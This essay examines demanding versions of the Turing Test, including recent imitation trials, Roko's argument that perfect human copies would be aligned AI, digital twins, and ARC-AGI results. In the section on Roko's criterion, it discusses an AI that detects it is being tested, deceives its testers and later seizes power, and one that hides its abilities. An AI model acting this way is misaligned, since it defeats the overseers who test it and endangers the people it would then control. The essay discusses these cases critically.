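A score as high as 73 per cent also means that judges could have identified GPT-4.5 more often than not by reversing their verdicts. No judge could learn this, because the researchers gave no feedback between rounds. They argue that the AI may be a persuasive participant, as some people would be, and that humans might have done equally well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. That may be so, but a few practice rounds with feedback could have reversed the result.

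### A harder test for a small model

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave the same model a simple test and a harder, enhanced one. In the simple test, a participant chatted in a single window for two minutes and then decided whether the other side, which was always an AI, was human. In the enhanced test, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI in separate windows. The judge and the person worked together, and each earned a 50-cent bonus, doubling their pay, if the judge was right. A short quiz beforehand removed people who had not read the instructions.

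When the AI had no instructions to act human, participants were right in 28 of 41 simple games (68 per cent) and 27 of 29 enhanced ones (93 per cent). When a prompt asked it for typing errors, hesitation and slang, they were right in 18 of 41 (44 per cent) and 22 of 31 (71 per cent). Chance alone is unlikely to produce either difference.

The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, however. The simple test included no real people, so a participant who suspected everyone would have been right every time, and there was no way to measure how often participants mistook a person for an AI. The enhanced test also changed the format, time, pay and instructions together, so the experiment can't show which changes helped.

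The trial used Llama 3.2 1B. The LLaMa model that passed in San Diego has about 400 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). With only 31 games, the 95 per cent interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 53 to 84 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that a small model fails a moderately demanding test, but it provides little evidence about the best models. Its most useful feature is the shared bonus, which brings the design closer than San Diego's to what Barnett means by adversarial.

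Rahimov and colleagues also describe two trials in which judges usually identified older models. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97 per cent of cases. In Restrepo's trial, held over WhatsApp in sessions of about seven minutes, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 games out of 10.

### An hour in Finnish

The longest sessions in a recent trial took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail there, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The prediction was wrong. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the AI and 3 were undecided.

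The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, because every participant had to act as judge and comparison human at once and spent much of the time answering someone else. That is about as many questions as judges asked in the five-minute games in San Diego, and fewer than in the 15-minute games there.

The sample of judges was also small, which made the test easier to pass, because a pass meant only that the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The result is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about two thirds. The researchers also told the model how long each human answer was, so that it could write about the same amount.

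This trial does answer Bergen's doubt about prompts. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. It produced instructions to be brief, forget details, sometimes answer evasively and avoid lists. Apart from the note about length, they used the prompt unchanged. By 2026, then, a model could work out for itself much of what it takes to seem human.

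Expertise might change which signs judges rely on. In 23 judgements, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided, because the AI had usually written the more colloquial reply. An informed judge would at least have known that a model can write slang. Judges who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better, but they made only 24 such judgements, so the advantage could be chance.

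Knowledge of a particular subject may also help judges detect an AI. Segersven and Henttonen summarise an earlier trial among rock climbers in which the model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Other ways to change the test

Several recent studies changed the channel or the judge. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time, which suggests that a voice still gives judges useful clues. Nine AI models averaged 45 per cent on the same task and the best scored 63, so replacing the people with those models would not have made the test stricter.

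AI judges can be effective in text, however. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes trials in which one AI tried to detect another that was imitating a third party. When Google's Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude detected it 40 per cent of the time after one exchange and 90 per cent after three or more. Ministral, a weaker model, did no better with more exchanges. If human judges are similar, two hours would help an expert far more than it would help the average participant in San Diego.

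Extra material is also less useful when the judge can't ask questions. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) read group discussions, some written by AI, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to classify. The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), consisted of 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. Conversation was only one of its six tasks, which also included captioning images and estimating colours.

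### How far the trials fall short

The table compares the main live trials with the two sets of strict rules.

| Rules or trial | Session | Judges | Comparison humans | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's rules | At least 2 hours | Experts on AI and its failures | Experts on AI and its failures | – |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per participant | Chosen by a committee | Strangers to the judges | – |
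| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Median of 8 messages | Students and online workers | Students and online workers | 27% against GPT-4.5 with persona |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | Median of 22 messages | Online workers | Online workers | 41% against GPT-5 with persona |
| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced | 5 minutes | Online workers with a bonus | Online workers with a bonus | 71% against Llama 3.2 1B with prompt |
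| Segersven and Henttonen | 30–100 minutes, about 5 questions | Finnish volunteers | Finnish volunteers | 47%, with 8% undecided |

None of these trials had two hours of questioning or expert judges. The comparison humans were not experts either. Jones and Bergen list four options for future work: sessions of an hour or more, specialists in AI or psychology, payment for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Rahimov and colleagues did pay for correct verdicts, but only 50 cents, and only against a very small model. The newest model in the table is ChatGPT 5.2, and developers have since released stronger ones.

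A proper trial would not be especially large. If expert judges can identify the human 65 per cent of the time, and each game has one AI and one comparison human, the trial would need about 67 games for a four in five chance of detecting that the judges do better than guessing. At two hours a game, the judges and comparison humans would spend about 270 hours in total. A session of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet with the minimum of three trials takes 72 hours of interviews and produces only nine verdicts on the computer.

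## The version that demands a copy of any given person

An AI in the detection version may pretend to be anyone, but in the copy version it has to match one particular person.

The strictest statement of this version is *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, posted on 31 December 2024 by a writer called Roko on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. Roko defines a "Strong Form" of the Turing Test and argues that if machines can meet it, we can have friendly superintelligence. The definition is precise enough to calculate with, and the results are evidence against the argument.

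### The Strong Form

According to the Strong Form, every human H has a matching machine m(H), and no detector can statistically tell the two apart by their outputs if it uses at most 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The detector can be any combination of people and machines. In symbols:

for every H there is an m(H) such that, for every D with cost(D) ≤ B,

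|Pr[D(H) = 1] − Pr[D(m(H)) = 1]| ≤ ε

D(H) = 1 means that the detector D classifies its subject as the real person. B is the computing budget, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as undetectable. Roko states the definition in words and never gives a value for ε.

The order of the clauses matters. H comes first, so each person can have a different machine. The machine comes before the detector, so it has to withstand every detector within the budget, including one designed by somebody who knows how the machine works. If the detector came before the machine, each detector could face a machine made specially for it, and the claim would be far weaker. For example, a machine that had memorised only H's childhood would defeat a detector that asked only about H's childhood. The words "for every H" also make the claim easy to refute in principle, since a single person whom no machine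 could copy would be enough.

The comparison is statistical because people don't behave the same way twice. Roko imagines many copies of H, each living through about a year from a different ordinary starting point (sleepy, slightly tipsy, surprised), and compares them with many copies of m(H). If H would order soup on 60 days out of 100, m(H) must too, but it doesn't have to predict which days. The detector sees only outputs, so it can't take a blood sample. Roko also counts actions as outputs in *All of Roko's Comments + Replies*, because an AI has to send some signal to act.

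Roko calls the budget of 10³⁰ operations "very large, but not astronomical". The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), so it would need some 80,000 years to use up that budget. In Roko's EA Forum post of the same text, the budget is 10³⁵ operations, which is 100,000 times larger. Roko doesn't explain the figure in either version.

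Nobody could run the Strong Form as a test. It is a claim that the machines can exist, and it includes no method for building or recognising one. An organiser would need to restart many copies of a living person at the beginning of the same year, but the real H lives through that year only once. The organiser would also have to show that every possible detector would fail, which no number of failed detectors can prove.

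### Why such machines might exist

Roko's case for the Strong Form rests on computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. If the brain computes some function, other hardware can compute it too, and then no test can tell the two apart. Brains are noisy, but Roko argues that they must correct most of their noise, since otherwise nobody could think coherently for long. The Strong Form doesn't need brains to correct their noise, though, because a copy only has to match the spread of H's behaviour, and a random number generator can supply whatever noise remains.

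This is a reasonable argument that such machines are possible, at least for anyone who accepts computationalism, but a much weaker reason to expect one. Carlsmith also grants that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task that a brain can, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough. But he adds that the right software "may be very hard to create", and his estimate concerns skill at tasks, which two people can share while differing in most other ways.

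Spencer Ericson, a LessWrong commenter, similarly distinguished what is possible in theory from what anyone knows how to do. Roko replied by asking what the obstacle could be, given that OpenAI's o1 already matched the top 1 per cent of people on most short tasks. This assumes that skill at tasks carries over to imitating a person, which is doubtful. Another commenter estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that an AI would ever pass, at least without a superintelligence to build it, because there are so many possible detectors.

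### From copies to aligned AI

An AI is "aligned", in the usual sense, if it does what people want it to do. Roko uses a more specific definition. An AI is aligned, or friendly, if the world turns out exactly as it would have under the present system of human government, or at least if every outcome is exactly as probable as before. The argument in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* then runs as follows:

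1. For every person there is a machine that meets the Strong Form.
2. Replace one person with their machine, starting at the top, for example with the President of the United States.
3. Suppose this produced a statistically detectable change in what happens to the world. The rest of the world would then be a detector that can tell the machine from the person, which contradicts the first step. So there is no such change.
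4. Replace the next person, and continue until machines have taken over from everyone with any formal or informal control over the world.
5. No replacement made a detectable difference, so the machines together produce the same outcomes as the people did, and by definition they are aligned.

Nobody would have to be replaced. Roko suggests giving the machines the information that the people would have received and carrying out the machines' decisions, with robotic police and soldiers if necessary. But this changes the experiment, because the argument compares two worlds in which everyone else behaves as before, and people who knew that they were living under machines and robotic police might behave differently.

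A second version of the argument starts with the best possible team of up to 10 billion humans for achieving a good outcome, by any chosen measure, with the Earth's resources. The members need not ever have lived, as long as they are humanly possible. Replacing them one at a time with machine copies gives a machine government that is just as good. Roko expects the team to be "vastly superhuman", and points out that anyone who wants to stop AI altogether is limiting the future to human teams anyway. But the machines would be copies of imaginary people, who have left no letters or recordings to copy from.

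### The world as a detector

The third step uses the whole world as a detector, so the world has to fit within the budget. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, 8 billion brains use

8 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10³²

operations in a year of 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. That is about 250 times the budget on LessWrong, and a four-hundredth of the one on the EA Forum. In the LessWrong version, then, the argument fails. A change in the world's outcomes would reveal the machine only to a detector that the definition doesn't allow, so it contradicts nothing.

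Carlsmith's figure is very uncertain. He finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Operations a second per brain | The world's brains for a year | Within 10³⁰? | Within 10³⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | No | Yes |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10³² | No | Yes |
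| 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10³⁴ | No | Yes |
| 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁸ | No | No |

The smaller budget is too small even at the bottom of the plausible range, and this count leaves out all the world's computers.

One run of history can't show whether an outcome has become more likely, so the detector has to compare many runs with the person to many runs with the machine. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per person, the larger budget of 10³⁵ operations is enough to simulate about 400 years of world history. That allows 200 one-year runs with the person and 200 with the machine. If the chance of a war were near 50 per cent, the detector could reliably find only changes of about 14 percentage points or more. Several smaller changes, each undetectable, could together make an unlikely war likely. The Strong Form also compares only about a year of each life, but Roko's definition of alignment has no time limit.

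Roko admits that a detector the size of the world is "overkill" and expects that one placed around each person would work roughly as well. It would certainly need less computation. A thousand people who deal with a president use about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so even the smaller compute budget would be enough for about 30,000 such years. A president can affect the world only through what they say and do, so the thousand people would have seen whatever caused the change, but they might not recognise it. If the president would have refused one in ten thousand of the orders the machine signs, a detector may have to work out the consequences of each order to identify the ones that matter, which would again require the computation needed to simulate the world.

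### How undetectable differences add up

The argument has the same structure as the hybrid argument, a standard proof technique in cryptography. To show that nobody can tell two things apart, a cryptographer changes one into the other in small steps and shows that nobody can detect any single step. The total difference is at most the sum of the differences at each step, so if each of N replacements makes a difference of at most ε, the total is at most N × ε.

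Cryptographers can make ε so small that the sum is still negligible, but Roko has no guarantee that ε is that small. If ε is one in a million and N is 8 billion, the sum is 8,000. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 8,000 rules nothing out. To keep the sum to 1 per cent, each replacement could change the probability by no more than one in 800 billion. The argument is much stronger for fewer people. If ε is one in a million, replacing 10,000 officials changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1 per cent.

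The sum is a worst case, and differences in opposite directions would largely cancel out. But copies made by the same method would probably share its faults. Suppose 150 million voters each choose between two candidates as if by tossing a coin, and all of them are replaced by copies with a 50.01 per cent chance of choosing the first candidate. Each replacement changes that candidate's chance of winning by a few billionths, which is too little for any detector to find by rerunning the world. Together, the replacements raise it from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent.

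A detector that examined only one voter would need about 400 million votes from copies of the real person, and as many from copies of the machine, to find the bias reliably. If it had that many, the Strong Form would rule the bias out, since counting votes takes little computing. Roko doesn't say how many copies the detector may examine.

One commenter on the post compared the replacements to grains of sand, which seem harmless one at a time until the pile collapses. Roko replied that a thousand piles from the same well-mixed batch will differ a little but fall within the same distribution. That is true if the copies are perfect, but in the election the replacements come from a slightly different distribution, and nobody can detect the difference by examining just one of them.

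### A criterion that can't serve as a test

The first objection on LessWrong, from the user jimrandomh, was that an AI smarter than humans could deceive its testers. It could work out that it was in a test (as current models often do), behave as the testers wanted, and pursue its own goals once it was free. Roko answered that such an AI would fail the Strong Form, because the person it was supposed to copy would not have done that. If the person would have deceived the testers, the copy should too.

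Roko's opponent in the thread replied that a test is "something you do before it matters". If a bank teller passes the bank's test for trustworthiness and then empties the safe, it is no use saying the teller has now failed. Roko answered that an AI either meets the Strong Form or doesn't, because it is a mathematical criterion, like the centre of mass of a building, and not something anyone does.

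Roko can define a criterion this way, and "aligned if it meets the criterion" can be a valid theorem even if nobody can check the condition. But an engineer can find a building's centre of mass before anyone moves in, whereas someone has to put an AI in command of a real army to find out whether it behaves like a given general there. Roko's answer also relies on a broader criterion than the one in the post. The post covers about a year under ordinary conditions, while Roko's replies cover all circumstances, including those in which nobody is watching. An AI that imitated the general faithfully for a year and then seized power could meet the post's criterion. It would fail the broader one, but nobody would know that until it seized power.

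The opponent suspected that the theorem was just the circular claim "aligned AI = aligned AI". That isn't quite fair, since a perfect copy of a murderer would also meet the criterion. As Roko pointed out, history shows what millions of humans do together, so knowing that a machine would behave like a human is useful. However, nobody can know this in advance.

Ericson asked how long the copy would go on behaving like the original. Roko conceded that nothing guarantees it would, but expected that training could solve this by choosing the smallest model that imitates the person, which would have no room for a hidden agenda. The argument has some merit, since pretending to be someone while planning something else should take more machinery than being like them. However, developers don't search for the smallest model that fits their data, and Roko's own suggestion was to make copies by using a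 slightly superhuman AI to train a more limited one. The opponent worried most about systems made this way, because a Turing Test can't distinguish an AI that has lost its extra abilities from one that is hiding them.

### Humans as the standard

Another commenter accepted the idea of copies but objected to copying human institutions, arguing that they already have the faults people fear in AI. Dictators refuse to be corrected and seek power for its own sake, officials take bribes, and states have put enormous effort into pyramids and genocides. The commenter expected a faithful copy of human government to do the same. Roko replied that the most important thing was to be able to do at least as well with AI as without it, and knew of no other proposal that achieved this.

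That is defensible as a minimum standard, but by Roko's first definition, an AI that started a nuclear war would count as friendly as long as human leaders had been equally likely to start one. The second definition avoids this by having the AI copy the best possible team, but somebody has to decide what "best" means. Roko regards that as a political problem, separate from the technical one.

The commenter also noted that nothing in the scheme stops someone else from building a different kind of dangerous AI. Roko listed three problems: making the copies, solving the usual problems of human politics, and preventing others from building superintelligence that nobody understands. An opponent thought all three were hard and that failure at any of them would be catastrophic. Roko thought making the copies was the easiest "by a long shot".

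### Attempts to copy real people

Roko said experiments could settle how hard it is to copy a person. The Personal Imitation Game, which *Who are you?* introduced in November 2026, is a small version of the test that people can play. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two participants and must decide which one is a particular person the judge knows. The researchers built a system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages, and recruited 20 friends and colleagues.

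When the system played against the real person, judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When it played against friends who were also pretending to be that person, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95 per cent interval for the first result runs from about 43 to 82 per cent, so the judges may have been guessing or may have been quite good at identifying the real person.

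The rules also help the impersonator. Players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and may not ask questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" A detector under the Strong Form could ask that immediately. In an earlier study, the Individual Turing Test, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. Current methods failed when acquaintances were the judges but did far better when strangers were.

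Other researchers build "digital twins", AI models of particular people, and compare the twins' survey answers with those people's own. Twins need not score 100 per cent, because people contradict themselves when asked the same thing twice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins based on more than 500 answers per person were 71.7 per cent accurate on average. This is about 88 per cent of the accuracy achieved by predicting people's answers from their own earlier ones. That accuracy must therefore be about 82 per cent.

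These twins are further from being copies than the figures suggest. According to *Who are you?*, Peng and colleagues tested twins built from the same kind of data in 19 preregistered studies and found that the twins' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people. The twins did only modestly better than a model that knew nothing about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar weakness in personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. GPT-4, by now an old model, was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

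A twin can be highly accurate without any information about the person it copies. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 80 per cent of the time. If such twins replaced the whole population, a vote that would have split 80 to 20 would be unanimous.

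## Why matching every expert exceeds any one human

A perfect copy of one person needs only that person's skills. An AI in the preference version may need far more, because the judge can change the subject at every turn and the organiser can bring in a different expert each time. According to the breadth argument, any AI able to pass such a test must have expert knowledge of more subjects than any human.

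### The breadth argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The judge may ask about anything the channel can carry.
2. The comparison human may be the best expert on that question, or a panel of experts working together.
3. To pass, the AI must do at least as well as the comparison human.
4. No human is an expert in every field.
5. So whatever passes has a range that no human has.

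Suppose a cardiologist takes the AI's place and competes with the leading expert on each of ten subjects, winning half the turns in cardiology and one in twenty in each of the other nine. The cardiologist's overall win rate is (50 + 9 × 5) / 10, or 9.5 per cent. Someone who had mastered five of the ten subjects would still reach only 27.5 per cent.

The fourth premise depends partly on how long people live. If it takes ten years to become an expert, a person who studied from age 20 to 70 could master five fields. A clever generalist with a library and ten years for each question might match every specialist, but a session of 40 questions would last 400 years. The argument therefore assumes a sensible limit on reply time.

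The channel limits what "every field" can mean. An AI could match every surgeon in a text chat and still be unable to operate.

The argument depends most on its second premise, because if the comparison human is an average person, the AI needs only average knowledge and the conclusion fails. One commenter on *General intelligence test*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argued for this standard, saying that gifted and educated people shouldn't define human-level intelligence, but admitted that an AI at the average level might be unable to do many interesting tasks. Both points seem right, and they explain why the trials with students and online workers are no evidence of superhuman breadth.

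### Range and height

The argument is about range, the number of fields in which the AI is as good as an expert, rather than height, how far it exceeds the experts in a field. A chess program far exceeds human experts at chess, but it would lose as soon as the judge changed the subject. An AI that tied every turn would score 50 per cent, even if the right specialist could have written each of its replies. To reach 95 per cent, it would have to beat the expert outright in at least nine turns out of ten, since a tie counts as half a win.

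A team of humans could also pass by matching the experts. Ten specialists who took the AI's place, each answering the questions in their own field, would do as well as ten equally good specialists on the other side. A single machine that only matches the experts therefore has about the same range of expertise as a university faculty.

However, an AI can win some turns through breadth of knowledge alone. Suppose the judge asks whether to convert an old mill into flats. A good reply needs structural engineering, planning law and some knowledge of the local housing market. An engineer answering alone will have to guess at the law and the market, so an AI that only equals each specialist in their own field will usually write the better reply. If a fifth of the questions are like this, and the AI wins 90 per cent of them and half of the rest, its overall win rate is 58 per cent.

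A panel working together would remove most of this advantage, because the engineer could ask the lawyer. The same AI might therefore score 58 per cent against single experts and 50 per cent against a panel.

### One weak field

The third premise is ambiguous about whether the AI equals the experts on average or in every field. Suppose an AI wins 70 per cent of turns in each of nine fields and 10 per cent in a tenth. If the judge spreads questions evenly across the fields, the AI's win rate is (9 × 70 + 10) / 10, or 64 per cent, and it passes. It fails if an adversarial judge asks only about the tenth field, because its win rate is then 10 per cent.

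The judge can bring the win rate below 50 per cent by asking just over a third of the questions about the tenth field. If a share s of the questions is about that field, the win rate is 70 − 60s per cent, so 14 such questions are enough in a session of 40 turns.

If questions are spread evenly across fields, an AI could be this weak in three fields out of ten and still pass with 52 per cent. An average of 50 per cent therefore supports only the conclusion that the AI equals or beats the experts in most fields. No single human can do that, but the AI would still give poor help to a user with a question in one of the three weak fields.

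A fixed list of tasks can hide the weakness. If the organisers leave out the tenth field, the AI scores 70 per cent, and if developers know the list, they can train for it. Armstrong raised this worry about the ordinary test in an earlier post, *The flawed Turing test*, citing Campbell's law: the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it. He was willing to bet that the first machine to pass would not be intelligent.

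An adversarial judge prevents strengths from hiding weaknesses, but makes the test much harder to pass because the result depends on the AI's weakest field. To raise its win rate in the tenth field from 10 to 50 per cent, the AI has to improve its odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. If its odds in the other nine fields also improve ninefold, they rise from 7:3 to 21:1, a win rate of about 95 per cent. On these assumptions, an AI that only just reached Schrittwieser's AGI mark with an adversarial judge would already have reached his ASI mark in the other nine fields.

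Progress may be more uneven than that, since developers could work on the tenth field alone and leave the others at 70 per cent. Ties could also keep the AI below 95 per cent in fields where experts already answer almost perfectly. In either case, the AI would still be better than the experts in nine fields by the time it equalled them in the tenth.

The result also depends on what counts as a field. A judge who can't beat the AI at comic verse might beat it at limericks, or at Welsh limericks. The narrower the fields, the worse the AI's weakest one is likely to be. If every question were its own field, the AI would fail by losing a single turn. If the weakest field decides the result, the organisers would have to specify in advance how narrow a field can be.

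### No domains of stupidity

In *General intelligence test*, Armstrong proposed defining a general intelligence as one that "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment". This definition also depends on worst performance, whereas people usually think of a general intelligence as one that does well in most environments.

The proposal starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no algorithm can do well in every possible environment. A cleverer opponent could design an environment that penalises any given algorithm. Since nobody can test an AI in every environment, Armstrong wanted the judge to pick one that the AI could not have prepared for. The judge should keep the choice secret, and may change the rules or cheat. We learn more from a pass when the judge has fewer restrictions.

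This sets a lower minimum than expert parity. If the tenth field is comic verse, an AI that wins 10 per cent of turns against professional humorists may be doing as well as most people could, which is hardly stupid. An AI could therefore meet Armstrong's definition and still fail if an adversarial judge could consult experts. But it would also have to cope with situations that no expert has studied.

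Several commenters objected that "stupidly" was undefined, and Armstrong agreed that the idea was not yet well defined. Others thought the standard was too high because individual humans don't meet it. People fail at tasks as ordinary as finding a typo in an HTML file. Armstrong accepted that humans are stupid in many domains, and that groups with computers and enough time are much more general than individuals. Armstrong also conceded that the criteria were unfair to the AI, but could think of no method that was both sensitive and specific. A test strict enough to reject every AI that should fail would probably also reject some that should pass.

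Comparing the AI with a human makes the test fairer, because the AI loses only if the judge finds a task that the human does better. One commenter gave the example of a world where nothing that has happened before is likely to happen again. The human and the AI would both fail there, and the judge would have to declare a tie.

The commenters also disagreed about whether conversation is enough. One thought the Turing Test already covers real-world problems because the judge can discuss them. The reply was that describing an action, such as catching a ball, can be much easier than performing it. Someone suggested sending both participants a joystick, which the human would grip and the AI would control electronically.

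### Strange intelligence

An AI's weakest field might never catch up with the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, predict that AI will keep combining superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few humans would make. They call this pattern "strange intelligence" and the typical human pattern "familiar intelligence". Their main reason is that AI systems differ from people in how they are built, what they learn from and their goals, so even when both reach the same answers, they use different methods, which fail in different cases.

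The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any overall score depends on how someone lists and weights them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different number. Even in the ten-field example, the same AI scores anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent depending on which questions the judge chooses.

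Some argue that one absurd mistake does not disprove general intelligence. Researchers can make an image classifier badly mislabel a picture by changing it in ways people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features people can't see, although critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI has broad abilities.

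If this is right, an adversarial judge may always be able to defeat even an AI that surpasses experts in almost every field. Failing the test would then be only weak evidence about an AI's overall ability, though passing would be very strong evidence. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to behave like a normal human before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

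An adversarial judge also looks only for the AI's blind spots. A judge who looked for human blind spots could ask the experts to calculate a hundred digits of pi without paper, and they would all fail.

The prediction that AI abilities will always be uneven is plausible but hard to refute, because an AI that overcomes one weakness may still have another. Some of the examples also matter little to a chat-based test. Manual dexterity can't be tested by chat, and trouble with counting, which Schneider mentions, was a complaint about much older chatbots. Unevenness would keep AI from passing a strong Turing Test only if humans always remained better at something a judge could ask for in a chat.

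### Puzzles as a judge's weapon

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to find such tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the first version in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows how a few grids of coloured squares change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the benchmarks, chooses tasks that are relatively easy for humans and hard for AI, as an adversarial judge would. When it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, language models on their own scored 0 per cent, and systems that reason before answering scored below 10 per cent.

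In an online debate about that year's models, one participant argued that any competent panel of judges should include ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which use grids of coloured squares, and that language models therefore couldn't pass a rigorous Turing Test. The opponent dismissed this as a dispute about definitions, but the rules allow such puzzles. Judges may ask anything, and Turing's own sample dialogue includes a chess problem.

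The puzzles would have been of little use in the short text trials. The largest grids are 30 by 30, so writing one out with a digit for each cell's colour takes 900 characters. A puzzle of that size with three worked examples has seven grids, or 6,300 characters, which would fill 21 messages of 300 characters. The five-minute games in San Diego had a median of eight messages. The comparison human would also find rows of digits much harder to read than a picture, so the judge would lose part of the advantage.

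Whether an AI matches humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task and at least two solved it, so humans can collectively solve 100 per cent of the tasks. According to an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the average person scores 66 per cent, while the pooled answers of five to ten people include every correct one. An AI that scored 80 per cent would beat the average person but could lose to a small panel with no experts on it.

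ARC-AGI-2 is no longer much of a challenge for the best AI systems. ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's annual competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open Chinese model, that scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours using four graphics cards.

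ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for AI for only about six months. It consists of simple games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to explore to find out what to do. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for frontier AI. The table shows later results from ARC Prize and Faisal for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and condenses it when the game runs long.

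| AI | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI at launch | March | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a popular comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous increase. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness.

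The adapter seems the fairer choice for a Turing Test, because the comparison human also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize now reports both results, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

A poor test setup can make a model's abilities look more uneven than they are. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but did badly at the benchmark's games. No leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

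ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. By this measure, Astra was better than people at the games, but the foundation had not selected them for skill at puzzles, so the result does not show that Astra is better than expert puzzle solvers.

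A judge could still use these games against many other systems. On the leaderboard, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, scores 61.3 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7 and 2.6 per cent. Both are far more uneven than the leading models, so a judge could expose their weakness just by switching from the puzzles to the games.

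Despite these results, the best models may still have weak fields. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive" but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on a very hard mathematics benchmark but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Scores on different benchmarks are only a rough guide to how uneven a model's abilities are.

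According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to look for the next weakness in AI, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Most people would also find such tasks hard, so a judge who used them to tell an AI from humans might need the humans to be experts.

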